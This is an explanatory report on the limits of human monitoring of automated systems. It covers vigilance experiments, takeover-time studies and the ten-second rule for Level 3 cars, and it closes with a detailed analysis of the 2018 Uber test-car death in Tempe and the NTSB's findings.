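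More recent studies disagree about how much mental work it takes to supervise a partly automated car. Some found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable amount, while others found about as much as in manual driving. Vasta and Biondi (2025) did a meta-analysis because of this conflict, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

### Boredom, overload or an artificial task

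Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008) that the vigilance decrement occurs because watching continuously for a rare signal uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Another explanation is boredom, in which the task is so undemanding that people's minds wander, or they go on responding mechanically without really looking. In *Vigilance* (2014), a review written for Sandia National Laboratories about guards on sentry duty, See judged resource theory the best supported account. Brain-imaging studies have linked the decrement to changes in blood flow, but it is still unclear what the "resources" are.

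A harder task should improve performance if the boredom theory is right and worsen it if the overload theory is right. In one experiment, people watching three displays at once began to get worse from the first signal. People also miss more signals when there are more harmless events around them, even if the signals are just as frequent. Both results favour the overload theory. But Adams and colleagues found little or no decline when people watched between six and 36 sources for several hours, although they missed many signals throughout. Other work suggests that a little extra mental demand helps and anything beyond that makes performance worse.

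Peter Hancock challenged both camps in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013). He argued that experimenters and designers largely create the decrement by making people stare at a display they did not choose, at a pace they cannot control. The argument has some merit, since hardly anyone outside a laboratory watches a pointer for two hours. But Klein and Feltmate describe a similar decline in jumping spiders, whose detection rate fell from about 57% to 40% over roughly 12 minutes, and resentment of an imposed task is unlikely to be the reason. Even if Hancock is right, somebody else also sets the display and pace for a Patriot operator in automatic mode, so his argument would be a reason to redesign the job but would not make the people doing it now any more reliable.

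There is a further dispute about what actually changes when people miss more signals. They may become worse at telling a signal from its background, or they may demand more evidence before they respond. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms, which are responses to signals that were not there. It measures sensitivity as:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose a watcher's hit rate falls from 85% to 70%. If the false-alarm rate stays at 5%, d′ drops from about 2.7 to 2.2, so the watcher has become less sensitive. If the false-alarm rate also falls, to about 1.6%, d′ stays at about 2.7 and the watcher has only become more cautious about reporting a signal.

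Many studies have found that people become more cautious about reporting signals as a watch goes on. One explanation, supported by an analysis of 30 published experiments, is that they start out expecting too many signals and gradually learn how rare they are. A supervisor who becomes more cautious misses more of the machine's errors but also makes fewer needless interventions, so some of the decline in detection could be a sensible adjustment. It is harder to establish whether sensitivity also falls, because people in these experiments make so few false alarms that the number can hardly drop further, and growing caution can then look like falling sensitivity.

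People may also have stopped looking for a while. In 2021 McCarley and Yamani found signs of lower sensitivity, more caution in responding and more lapses. Other researchers applied the same method to a larger set of data and found evidence of lapses but not of lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate expect that no single explanation will cover all the results, which seems right given how much they vary from task to task. The distinction still matters in practice, because a camera can detect that a driver has looked away but not that the driver is waiting for stronger evidence before braking.

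### Breaks, training and planted failures

The evidence for breaks is fairly good. It includes Mackworth's half-hour rest and a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Noyes notes that Mackworth also got better results by shortening the watch and telling people how they were doing. Giving them amphetamines helped in the short term. An air-defence unit can rotate its operators, though probably not in the middle of an attack. A lone driver has nobody to take over the watching, but can go back to driving by hand.

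Short spells of automation may do little harm to people's ability to take over again. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues alternated ten minutes of manual work with ten minutes in which the computer did one of three tasks. People did not perform significantly worse when they took the task back. But while the computer was in control, they noticed only between a quarter and a half of its small lapses, depending on the task.

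In several studies, people who practised with frequent signals later detected more of them, even when the signals became rare. In another, several hundred practice trials made detection so automatic that performance stayed steady throughout the watch. But Teichner suspected, based only on his own experience as a subject in such experiments, that each additional session also made people less willing to try.

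A supervisor could get the benefit of frequent signals on the job if the system occasionally displayed a false failure. The experiments with variable reliability give some reason to think this would work. It would be easier on a radar screen than on a road, because an instructor can add an imaginary aircraft to a display but cannot safely have a car steer at a real lorry. However, if people are cautious about intervening because they have learned that signals are rare, planted failures will make them less cautious, and they may then intervene more often when the machine is right. A missile crew would also need to know immediately after each test that the aircraft was imaginary.

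### From the screen to the car and the missile battery

Some researchers have tested professionals in more realistic settings. The closest case to a missile crew is a study, described by See, of operators at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command. Researchers added simulated aircraft to the live picture that the operators used to identify traffic entering Canadian airspace. Performance did not decline overall with time on watch, but it did on the midnight shift, the only shift to show the effect, which ran until seven in the morning. See regards this as entirely consistent with the laboratory results, but that reading is generous, because the decline in laboratory studies is not usually limited to night work. The result suggests that trained people doing their real jobs can sustain their performance better than students watching a clock, at least when they are not short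 of sleep.

Other professionals did less well. Of 42 security-camera operators who watched a 90-minute video from diamond-processing plants, 23% lost concentration in the first half-hour and 60% in the second. Thirty ship's officers took a separate test before and after a four-hour watch in a realistic bridge simulator, and they reacted more slowly and had more lapses after the watch. They had become less alert, but the test did not measure whether they would have missed another ship.

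Experiments cannot easily reproduce how rarely real machines fail. The consistent machines in the 1992 experiment failed 12 or 42 times an hour. If a car made one dangerous error in 1,000 hours, an experiment in which 40 people each supervised it for two hours would have a 92% chance of producing no errors at all. To see 100 failures, researchers would need about 100,000 hours. They therefore use machines that fail far more often than real ones, and their participants never build up the trust of an owner whose car has driven well for a year, so the experiments may understate complacency.

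The experiments may also overstate how often people miss failures. A driver who may die if he misses a lorry has more reason to pay attention than a student who loses nothing by missing a drifting gauge. Missile crews also work in teams, and See's review reports that pairs of observers detect more targets than people watching alone, though two operators looking at the same wrong label on the same screen may still make the same mistake. The experiments are therefore most useful for comparing designs, such as a consistent machine with a variable one, and a 33% catch rate in a computer game is not an estimate of the rate in a Tesla or a Patriot battery.

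Most of these tests also end when the participant presses a key. A driver who notices that the car is heading for a barrier still has to decide whether to brake or steer, and then do it, before the car reaches it.

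## Experiments on taking back control of a car

To take over from an automated car, a driver has to notice the alert, look up, understand the situation, choose what to do, act, and then stabilise the car. These steps overlap. Drivers may have their hands on the wheel before they understand why, and may still be checking the mirrors as they start to brake. A Level 2 driver may get no alert, and must also realise that the car will not deal with the hazard.

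Researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from the alert, or from the first sign of the hazard, to the driver's first deliberate braking or steering. This measure leaves out the last step of the takeover and reveals little about how well the driver understood the situation. For example, a driver who swerves into an occupied lane after one second would have a short takeover time.

### Five seconds or seven

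In *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues compared warnings given to drivers five and seven seconds before they would reach a hazard. In a BMW driving simulator, 32 BMW employees travelled along a motorway in an automated car at 120 km/h while doing a visual task on a screen. The researchers had told them that the automated system was flawless and would alert them if they had to take over. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved aside, revealing an accident in their lane, and the alert sounded. They could stop or steer into the empty middle lane. A second group drove the same route manually and got no alert.

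Drivers with a five-second warning began to brake after 2.06 seconds on average, and those with a seven-second warning began after 3.10 seconds. The second group therefore used about half of the two extra seconds to decide what to do and had the other half left for the manoeuvre. The manual drivers acted about 1.2 seconds after the accident came into view.

The automated groups also drove more roughly. Their strongest acceleration, which includes braking and sideways movement, averaged 6.8 m/s² with five seconds' warning and 5.7 m/s² with seven, compared with 2.9 and 1.8 m/s² for manual drivers with the same time available. In both automated groups, fewer than half of the drivers who changed lanes looked over their shoulder first. Failing to look did no harm because the lane was empty, but it might have caused a second crash in traffic.

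After exclusions, the results covered only 28 drivers using automation and 13 driving manually, and the difference in acceleration between the two warning times was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people handle the car roughly when they take over than that a seven-second warning is better than a five-second one. Its results also don't separate the effect of automation from that of the screen, because the drivers using automation were looking at a screen while the manual drivers watched the road.

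### What makes a takeover slow

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest times came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had no reason to hurry.

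To find out what causes the variation, Zhang and colleagues looked at studies that had tested the same takeover under two different conditions.

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a device in the hand | 1.33 s slower |
| Having had the eyes closed | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
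| An alert, compared with none | 0.58 s faster |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
| A sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert alone | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and the type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, perhaps because older drivers react more slowly but take over promptly out of caution.

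Drivers who have more time to take over take longer to do so because they use the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish how fast drivers can take over from how fast they think they need to, and they advise engineers against treating a short takeover time as a goal in itself. Holding a phone does hinder drivers, though. In related work by Zhang's group, drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the controls than to notice and understand the alert.

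Drivers get better at taking over with practice, which is a reason to distrust the overall average. In 92 of the 129 studies, the researchers tested the same people under more than one condition, so many of the recorded takeovers were not the driver's first. The owner of a real car may go months before having to take over for the first time.

### Why the average is misleading

The drivers in Gold's experiment were travelling at 120 km/h and were 167 metres from the accident when the five-second warning sounded. A driver who brakes after 2.06 seconds has 98 metres left and can stop by braking at 5.7 m/s², which is hard but possible on a dry road. After four seconds only 33 metres are left, and stopping would require nearly 17 m/s², far more than ordinary tyres allow, so the driver could avoid a collision only by steering round the wreck.

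The slowest drivers therefore matter more than the average. If 100 drivers all respond in 2.7 seconds, they may all be able to stop. If 95 respond in 2.2 seconds and five take 12, the average is still 2.7 seconds, but the five slow drivers crash.

Such slow responses do occur. The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show* describes a simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton in which individual drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. These were not emergencies, so some drivers may have been taking their time, but a designer cannot assume that all of them could have responded faster.

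Average takeover times give some indication of how slow drivers perform. Across the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, conditions with a higher mean also had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82. But researchers often left out people who never responded, who are the most likely to crash. Real crashes may also come from events too rare for any experiment, such as a driver falling asleep. For these reasons Zhang and colleagues declined to say how long a warning would be safe. But one earlier review concluded that less than seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver, and another concluded that ten seconds seemed adequate.

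Drivers take over fastest when a crash is imminent, and they often do so by braking or steering violently. Giving them less warning time would therefore probably shorten the average takeover time but make the takeovers worse.

### Watching the road and still crashing

All of this assumes that drivers who are looking at a hazard will respond to it. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested that assumption with 106 Volvo employees on a test track. Each rode in a car that steered itself and followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes of almost perfect automated driving, the vehicle in front swerved to reveal either an inflatable car or a bag of rubbish, about three seconds ahead.

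In the first of three experiments, the researchers asked 30 people to supervise the car but gave them no reminders. Eleven looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only six steered around it, but nobody crashed, because the car braked by itself.

In the other two experiments, the car did not brake for the obstacle, and the 76 drivers received warnings if they looked away too much. Sixty of them also had training, including videos, that explained that the car would not detect some obstacles. The warnings kept people's eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still hit the obstacle.

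Requiring people to hold the wheel had no apparent benefit. Of the 30 trained drivers who had to hold it, nine crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who did not have to. The difference is too small to suggest that holding the wheel was harmful.

The drivers who crashed were looking at the obstacle, and Victor and colleagues concluded that many had expected the car to deal with it. One said, "I trusted the car." Those who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average on a seven-point scale, and the others at 3.8. Drivers gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have been explaining away their failure to act. Misplaced trust is still a plausible explanation, and it would make these crashes cases of mode confusion rather than lapses of vigilance.

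The results show a limit to using gaze as a measure of attention. The reported percentages imply that nine of the 60 trained drivers glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, and that six of those nine crashed. Ten of the 51 who kept looking ahead also crashed. Looking away was therefore a strong warning sign, and a system that discourages it should prevent some crashes. But a check of where drivers were looking in those final seconds would have missed ten of the 16 trained drivers who crashed. A camera can show that a driver has seen the obstacle, but not what the driver expects the car to do.

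The 28% figure does not estimate how often drivers fail on real roads. The participants knew they were in an experiment, researchers were in the car, and some participants said afterwards that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. It is also unclear how many crashes the automation caused, because nobody met the same obstacles while driving by hand. The results better support the conclusion that good visual attention and explicit instructions were not enough to make people intervene.

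### Newer evidence from simulators and roads

In a 2026 simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers using a hands-off system made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than when driving manually, and came closer to a collision. Automation had no consistent effect on when they first looked at the hazard. When driving manually, most acted before a hazard had fully developed, for example while a pedestrian was still approaching the road. A driver supervising the system has reason to wait, because the car may slow down by itself, but waiting uses up the time available to respond.

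Nearly all takeover research has used simulators, and only five of the 129 studies in the 2019 meta-analysis used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, warns that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. As with the vigilance experiments, the simulator results could be too high or too low.

Researchers have begun to study takeovers in everyday driving, but it is hard to know when to start timing the driver's response. In a simulator the experimenter decides when the alert sounds, whereas many Level 2 drivers on the road intervene without one. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) instead measures the time from the driver's first action to the moment the automation switched off. This makes it possible to compare real interventions, but not to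 tell how long the driver had been able to see the problem. The method also leaves out hazards that drivers missed, so it cannot show what share of hazards they catch.

The same paper cites a review that concluded drivers respond to takeovers much as they do to emergencies in manual driving. In the most promising models, the driver gathers evidence until there is enough to justify acting. On such a model, Victor's drivers may have needed more evidence than usual because they strongly believed at first that the car would brake, and its failure to slow down changed their minds too late.

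### The ten-second rule

Regulators acted before researchers had agreed on a safe time budget. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving "automated lane keeping systems", the regulatory term for a kind of Level 3 system. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing directions. According to *ALKS*, a guide from the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the original rules limited the systems to 60 km/h, so they mainly assisted in traffic jams. The later version allows speeds up to 130 km/h and lane changes.

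When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand". If the reason is known in advance, as with a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before getting there if nobody responds. If the reason is unexpected, such as roadworks or bad weather, the car must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. It keeps driving in the meantime, and must make the warning more insistent within four seconds.

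If the driver still does not take over, the car begins a "minimum-risk manoeuvre". Except after a severe failure, it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand began before starting this. The car turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally decelerating at no more than 4 m/s². It stops in its own lane or, if it can change lanes safely, somewhere better, such as the hard shoulder.

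At a constant speed, the distances are as follows:

| Speed | Distance in ten seconds | Braking distance at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | about 200 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | about 520 m |

The car may slow down during the ten seconds, which would shorten these distances. Even so, raising the speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h makes the car's task much harder, because it may have to drive itself safely for another half-kilometre after detecting that it needs help. At 130 km/h, the whole sequence takes about 19 seconds, so the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have taken control after the car had stopped.

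The rule does not guarantee ten seconds' notice of every hazard, because no system can give that much warning if a load falls off a lorry 60 metres ahead. The regulation therefore also requires the car to carry out an "emergency manoeuvre" when a collision is imminent. The car must brake as hard as necessary and may also swerve, whether or not the driver has responded. A car that complied could not keep driving towards an accident until its driver responded, as the one in Gold's simulator did. This is close to Bainbridge's principle that failures which unfold within seconds need an automatic response.

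Laboratory results may therefore be too pessimistic about approved Level 3 cars. Gold's drivers had five or seven seconds to take over, and *Highly automated driving*, a Level 3 simulator experiment from 2025, allowed eight. Some researchers would prefer a warning time that varies, so that a drowsy driver could get longer, and *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) explores this idea. But a car can only warn a driver earlier if it identifies the problem earlier, so this would help more with a motorway exit than with a load that has fallen onto the road.

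The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available to take over, by detecting at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the previous 30 seconds. If the car doesn't detect them, it warns the driver, and after no more than 15 seconds it must issue a transition demand. So a driver who lost consciousness just after giving those signs could be unavailable for 55 seconds before the car began to stop. That would be intolerable in a Level 2 car, but a Level 3 car should be able to drive itself for that long.

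Another provision requires the car to switch off any film or game on its built-in screens when it issues a transition demand. The car cannot switch off a phone in the driver's hand, although handheld devices were among the main causes of slow takeovers in the meta-analysis.

The main weakness of the Level 3 design is that all these protections depend on the car detecting the problem. If it fails to detect an obstacle, it will neither alert the driver nor brake, and the driver may legitimately be watching a film. Drivers will catch almost none of these errors, so a Level 3 car has to make far fewer of them than a Level 2 car, whose driver should at least be looking at the road.

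### Google's decision and the carmakers' answer

Google concluded that it should not rely on handovers. In the autumn of 2012, it lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees from outside the project for the motorway part of their commute. The employees promised in writing to pay attention all the time, and knew that a camera was filming them. The company reported in October 2015 that they soon stopped paying attention. While his car was travelling at 65 mph, one man turned round and searched the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone. Google considered ways to keep people engaged, but decided to build cars that never needed a person to take over. The project later became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis.

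The episode is anecdotal evidence, because Google did not publish how many people it watched or how often they looked away. It is also stronger evidence against Level 2 than against Level 3, because the employees were required to watch the road throughout and failed to. A Level 3 driver is allowed to search the back seat, so the question is whether the car can get the driver's attention back on the road in time. Google doubted that too, because a person who has just looked up may not understand the traffic well enough to make a good decision. The drivers' rough braking and missing shoulder checks in Gold's experiment support that concern.

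Makers of Level 3 cars, by contrast, accepted that drivers would stop watching, and relied on the alert and the automatic stop to make this safe. For this to be credible, they had to limit the system to conditions it could handle without help for at least ten seconds, which in practice meant certain motorways and low speeds.

### Level 3 cars in late 2026

Those restrictions made the cars hard to sell. S&P Global (2026) reported in April that BMW was dropping its Level 3 system, Personal Pilot, from the updated 7 Series. Mercedes-Benz was expected to remove its system, Drive Pilot, from the updated S-Class and EQS, even after raising its top speed in Germany to 95 km/h. Stellantis had shelved a third system, AutoDrive, in 2025. Buyers had paid €6,000 to €7,000 for a feature they could seldom use and that often switched itself off. BMW's head of research and development said that demand was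 too low for Level 3 to be profitable.

Drive Pilot reached American customers in late 2023. In January 2026, Dnistran reported in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* that Mercedes had temporarily withdrawn it, leaving no eyes-off system on sale to private buyers in the United States. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph, but will meanwhile sell American S-Class buyers what it calls "Level 2++".

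Mercedes has therefore gone back to asking drivers to watch the road. DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that the company's next American system will work hands-free on approved highways at up to 85 mph from spring 2027. It will be useful on far more journeys than Drive Pilot was, largely because the driver remains responsible for noticing whatever the car misses. The withdrawals are evidence that Level 3 was a poor product, not that drivers failed to respond to its alerts.

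Other companies are still moving towards Level 3. Carscoops' *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See* (2026) announced Volkswagen's system in July, but according to Vimal's *Volkswagen cleared for Level 3 autonomous driving trials in China* (2026), the company is still testing in Hefei, under a permit that also covers large-scale data collection. According to Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026), General Motors (GM) plans to launch an eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, then extend it to its large petrol SUVs and pickups. GM has given no date for the wider release.

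No crash record is large enough to show whether Level 3 handovers are safe. Victor and colleagues cite a Swedish estimate of one crash with severe or fatal injuries for every 126 million km that passenger cars travel on motorways. If 5,000 Level 3 cars each covered 2,000 km a year with the system switched on, and were as safe as ordinary cars, they would have one such crash about every 13 years. To show with 95% confidence that they were no more dangerous, they would need to travel about 380 million km without one, which would take 38 years. Minor collisions are more common and could give an answer sooner, but only if carmakers published how far their customers had driven in Level 3 mode and how often nobody responded to the alert.

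## The Uber test-car death in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a crash with a self-driving car. The car, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, recorded everything it detected, and a camera filmed the employee in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) therefore gives an unusually precise account of what the car and its supervisor were doing.

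Uber's rules required the operator to watch the road and the system throughout, with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency. These are a Level 2 driver's duties, although Uber was developing the system for Level 4. But her position differed from that of a Level 2 car's owner. Uber paid her to watch, had given her three weeks' training and banned the use of phones. She was also supervising unfinished software, on an 11.2-mile loop that she had completed 73 times. So although the crash is good evidence of how supervision can fail, it doesn't show how ordinary owners behave.

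### The last six seconds

The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph, just under the speed limit. The road was dry and had street lights. Herzberg was crossing from the central reservation, on the car's left, about 115 metres short of the nearest crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The people |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | The operator looks down |
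| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and the system classes her as a vehicle | Herzberg is about 107 metres ahead, in the left-turn lanes |
| 5.2 | Reclassed as an unknown object, assumed to be stationary | |
| 4.2 | Reclassed as a vehicle, assumed to be stationary | |
| 3.9 | Still a vehicle, now expected to continue along the left lane | The car leaves a bend; Herzberg has just entered the left lane |
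| 3.8 to 2.7 | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Reclassed as a bicycle, at first assumed to be stationary, then expected to continue along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | Reclassed as an unknown object, partly in the car's path; the system plans to steer round it | |
| 1.2 | Reclassed as a bicycle, fully in the car's path; steering round it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins | |
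| About 1 | | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | The operator turns the wheel, which switches off the automation |
| 0 | Impact at 39 mph | |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but the software failed to predict her path correctly. It based its predictions partly on the type of object, and normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It also used the object's earlier positions, but discarded them whenever the classification changed. It therefore treated Herzberg, who was walking steadily across the road, as a series of new objects, some stationary and others about to travel alongside the car. It did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact.

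The software never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian. If it had consistently classed her as one, it might have inferred from her movement that she was crossing, but Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people doing this, and Uber had trained them for this with scenarios that used motorised dummies.

### The one-second delay

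When the system found that only hard braking or a sharp manoeuvre could prevent a collision, it waited one second before responding. Uber called this delay "action suppression". The company was worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator time to take over. But no alert sounded when the delay began, so an operator who was not already watching had no way of knowing that it had.

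Uber limited the car's braking to 7 m/s², about three-quarters of what the Volvo could achieve on that road. If the car could still avoid a crash within that limit after the delay, it braked as hard as the limit allowed. If it could not, it sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

The late prediction and the gentle braking were at least as important as the delay, which attracted much of the criticism. Uber limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² for each second that passed. At that rate the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, but it had only 1.2 seconds left when the delay began. Based on the recorded speeds, it was then about 22 metres from Herzberg. If it had started braking immediately under the same limits, it would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph. With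 the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph, which is much easier to survive.

### What Uber left to the operator

The Volvo came from the factory with a system that warned of collisions and braked automatically for pedestrians and cyclists, but it was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber gave two technical reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise commands if both systems sent them. Turning off Volvo's system for these reasons still left its work to the operator.

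Volvo later simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 versions of Herzberg's walk with slightly different speeds and angles. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before the impact and begun to brake 1.4 seconds before it. Even with no action from the operator, the car missed her in 17 versions, because slowing down gave her time to get clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

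These results come from the manufacturer and assume that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo rated the system to prevent or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, so the car was also at the edge of the system's range. Other tests partly support the results. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. In tests by the European safety body Euro NCAP, a Volvo saloon with the same generation of technology avoided an adult crossing the road at speeds up to 37 mph. Volvo's braking would very likely have made the collision much less severe, and would probably have prevented it.

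Uber had also cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one. Previously, one sat in the driver's seat and the other sat beside them, recording unusual events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, Uber fitted a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it put more cars on the road. The operator in Tempe therefore had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. A colleague beside her might have seen Herzberg and would certainly have noticed that a television programme was playing.

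That left the camera pointed at the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rules, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Uber therefore knew that some operators used their phones, but because its checks were neither regular nor random, the 18 cases are not a measure of how common this was.

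### What the operator was doing

The NTSB analysed where the operator looked during the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads. She spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had placed her phone. In the last three minutes or so she looked there 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Records from a streaming service showed that her account had been playing a television show continuously since before the car left Uber's garage.

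She told investigators that she had been using the tablet, but its records showed no interaction for 19 minutes before the crash. Marc Green, an expert witness who has written a long critique of the investigation, reports instead in *Death By Uber 4* that she said she was communicating with Uber's base on Slack, a messaging service, as part of her work. The streaming records do not prove that she was watching the programme at any particular moment, but together with the pattern of her glances, they make that the most likely explanation.

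Her behaviour looks more like complacency than the vigilance decrement. She had seen the car complete this route many times, and she was already looking down and handling something in the console before it reached a public road. Her longest glance away lasted 26.5 seconds and came more than 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. But the case cannot show how much of her behaviour came from the automation, because there is no comparable footage of her driving an ordinary car, and some people watch their phones while driving those too.

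The operator's response to an earlier alert favours designs that alert the driver. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could respond to a request even though she was not watching reliably. She might have been quicker in an emergency, but the alert before the impact gave her only 0.2 seconds.

### Whether an attentive person could have stopped

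The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It measured the available time from when the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds and about 74 metres before the impact. The radar had detected Herzberg earlier, but the NTSB did not count that time because the car was still in a bend, where drivers do not usually look beyond their own lane. It calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of reaching the straight could have stopped in time.

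That deadline appears too strict. The board subtracted the 2.1 seconds the car would take to stop, but a braking car covers only about half the distance it would cover at a constant speed. At the braking rate police measured there, the car could stop from 44 mph in about 21 metres. The driver would therefore have had roughly 2.7 seconds to start braking, minus the fraction of a second the brakes take to reach full force.

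Green argues that the operator's looking away had no effect on the outcome. Herzberg wore a dark coat, her bicycle had no side reflectors, and she approached from the side at a place where few drivers would expect anyone. He thinks many or most people driving an ordinary car would have hit her, and that a supervisor who had watched a reliable system for dozens of laps would have been even slower to react.

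The visibility evidence is mostly against him. Four nights after the crash, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar clothing from 194 metres away. The test made a pedestrian easier to spot than on the night of the crash, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for. Herzberg becomes visible in Uber's video only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the road at night found it considerably brighter than it looks in the footage.

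Green has a better argument about supervision. Some drivers in Victor and colleagues' test-track experiment looked at an obstacle and still hit it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. An operator watching the road might likewise have waited for the Uber car to brake, but she would still have had a much better chance than an operator looking at the console. She did not need to stop completely to help, because full braking from just one second before the impact would have roughly halved the speed at which the car hit Herzberg. It is therefore hard to accept that her attention would have made no difference, though it is less certain that it would have saved Herzberg's life.

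### The probable cause

In November 2019 the three members of the NTSB's board unanimously found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. They found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency, all because of a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

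This ranking is hard to reconcile with the rest of the investigation. The board described people as very poor at monitoring automation for failures and called the operator's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the collision was "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*. Green asks why the board named the operator as the cause and Uber only as a contributor if her inattention was the predictable result of the job Uber had designed. He suspects that investigators chose the person whose actions came last, as he thinks they often do. He also points out that the board left the software's failure to recognise Herzberg out of the contributing factors, although it criticised Uber for this in a separate finding.

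The argument against excusing the operator is that watching television goes well beyond the gradual lapse of attention seen in monitoring experiments. Uber had banned phones, but she chose to use hers, and her account streamed a programme for the entire trip. The NTSB called her 26.5-second glance "deliberate engagement in visual distraction". Complacency may explain why she felt safe watching, but on this view it does not excuse her.

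Green's argument is also weaker where he relies on the rules for Level 3. He says the operator could expect the car to alert her to take over with enough time to respond. Uber's cars did give advance notice of some handovers, such as when they were about to leave the mapped area, but under the company's rules operators had to spot emergencies themselves.

The NTSB says that it does not assign blame, and it addressed all six of its recommendations to regulators, Uber or an association of state officials, which suggests that it did not regard the operator as the main thing to fix. The finding about the operator fairly describes the last failure before the crash, but it is a poor guide to preventing another. Telling operators more firmly to watch the road would have worked only if they all obeyed, whereas Volvo's braking would have worked even if the operator wasn't watching.

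### The prosecution

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks. The settlement spared the company a lawsuit that might have set a precedent on who is liable when such a car kills someone (Fortune, 2018).

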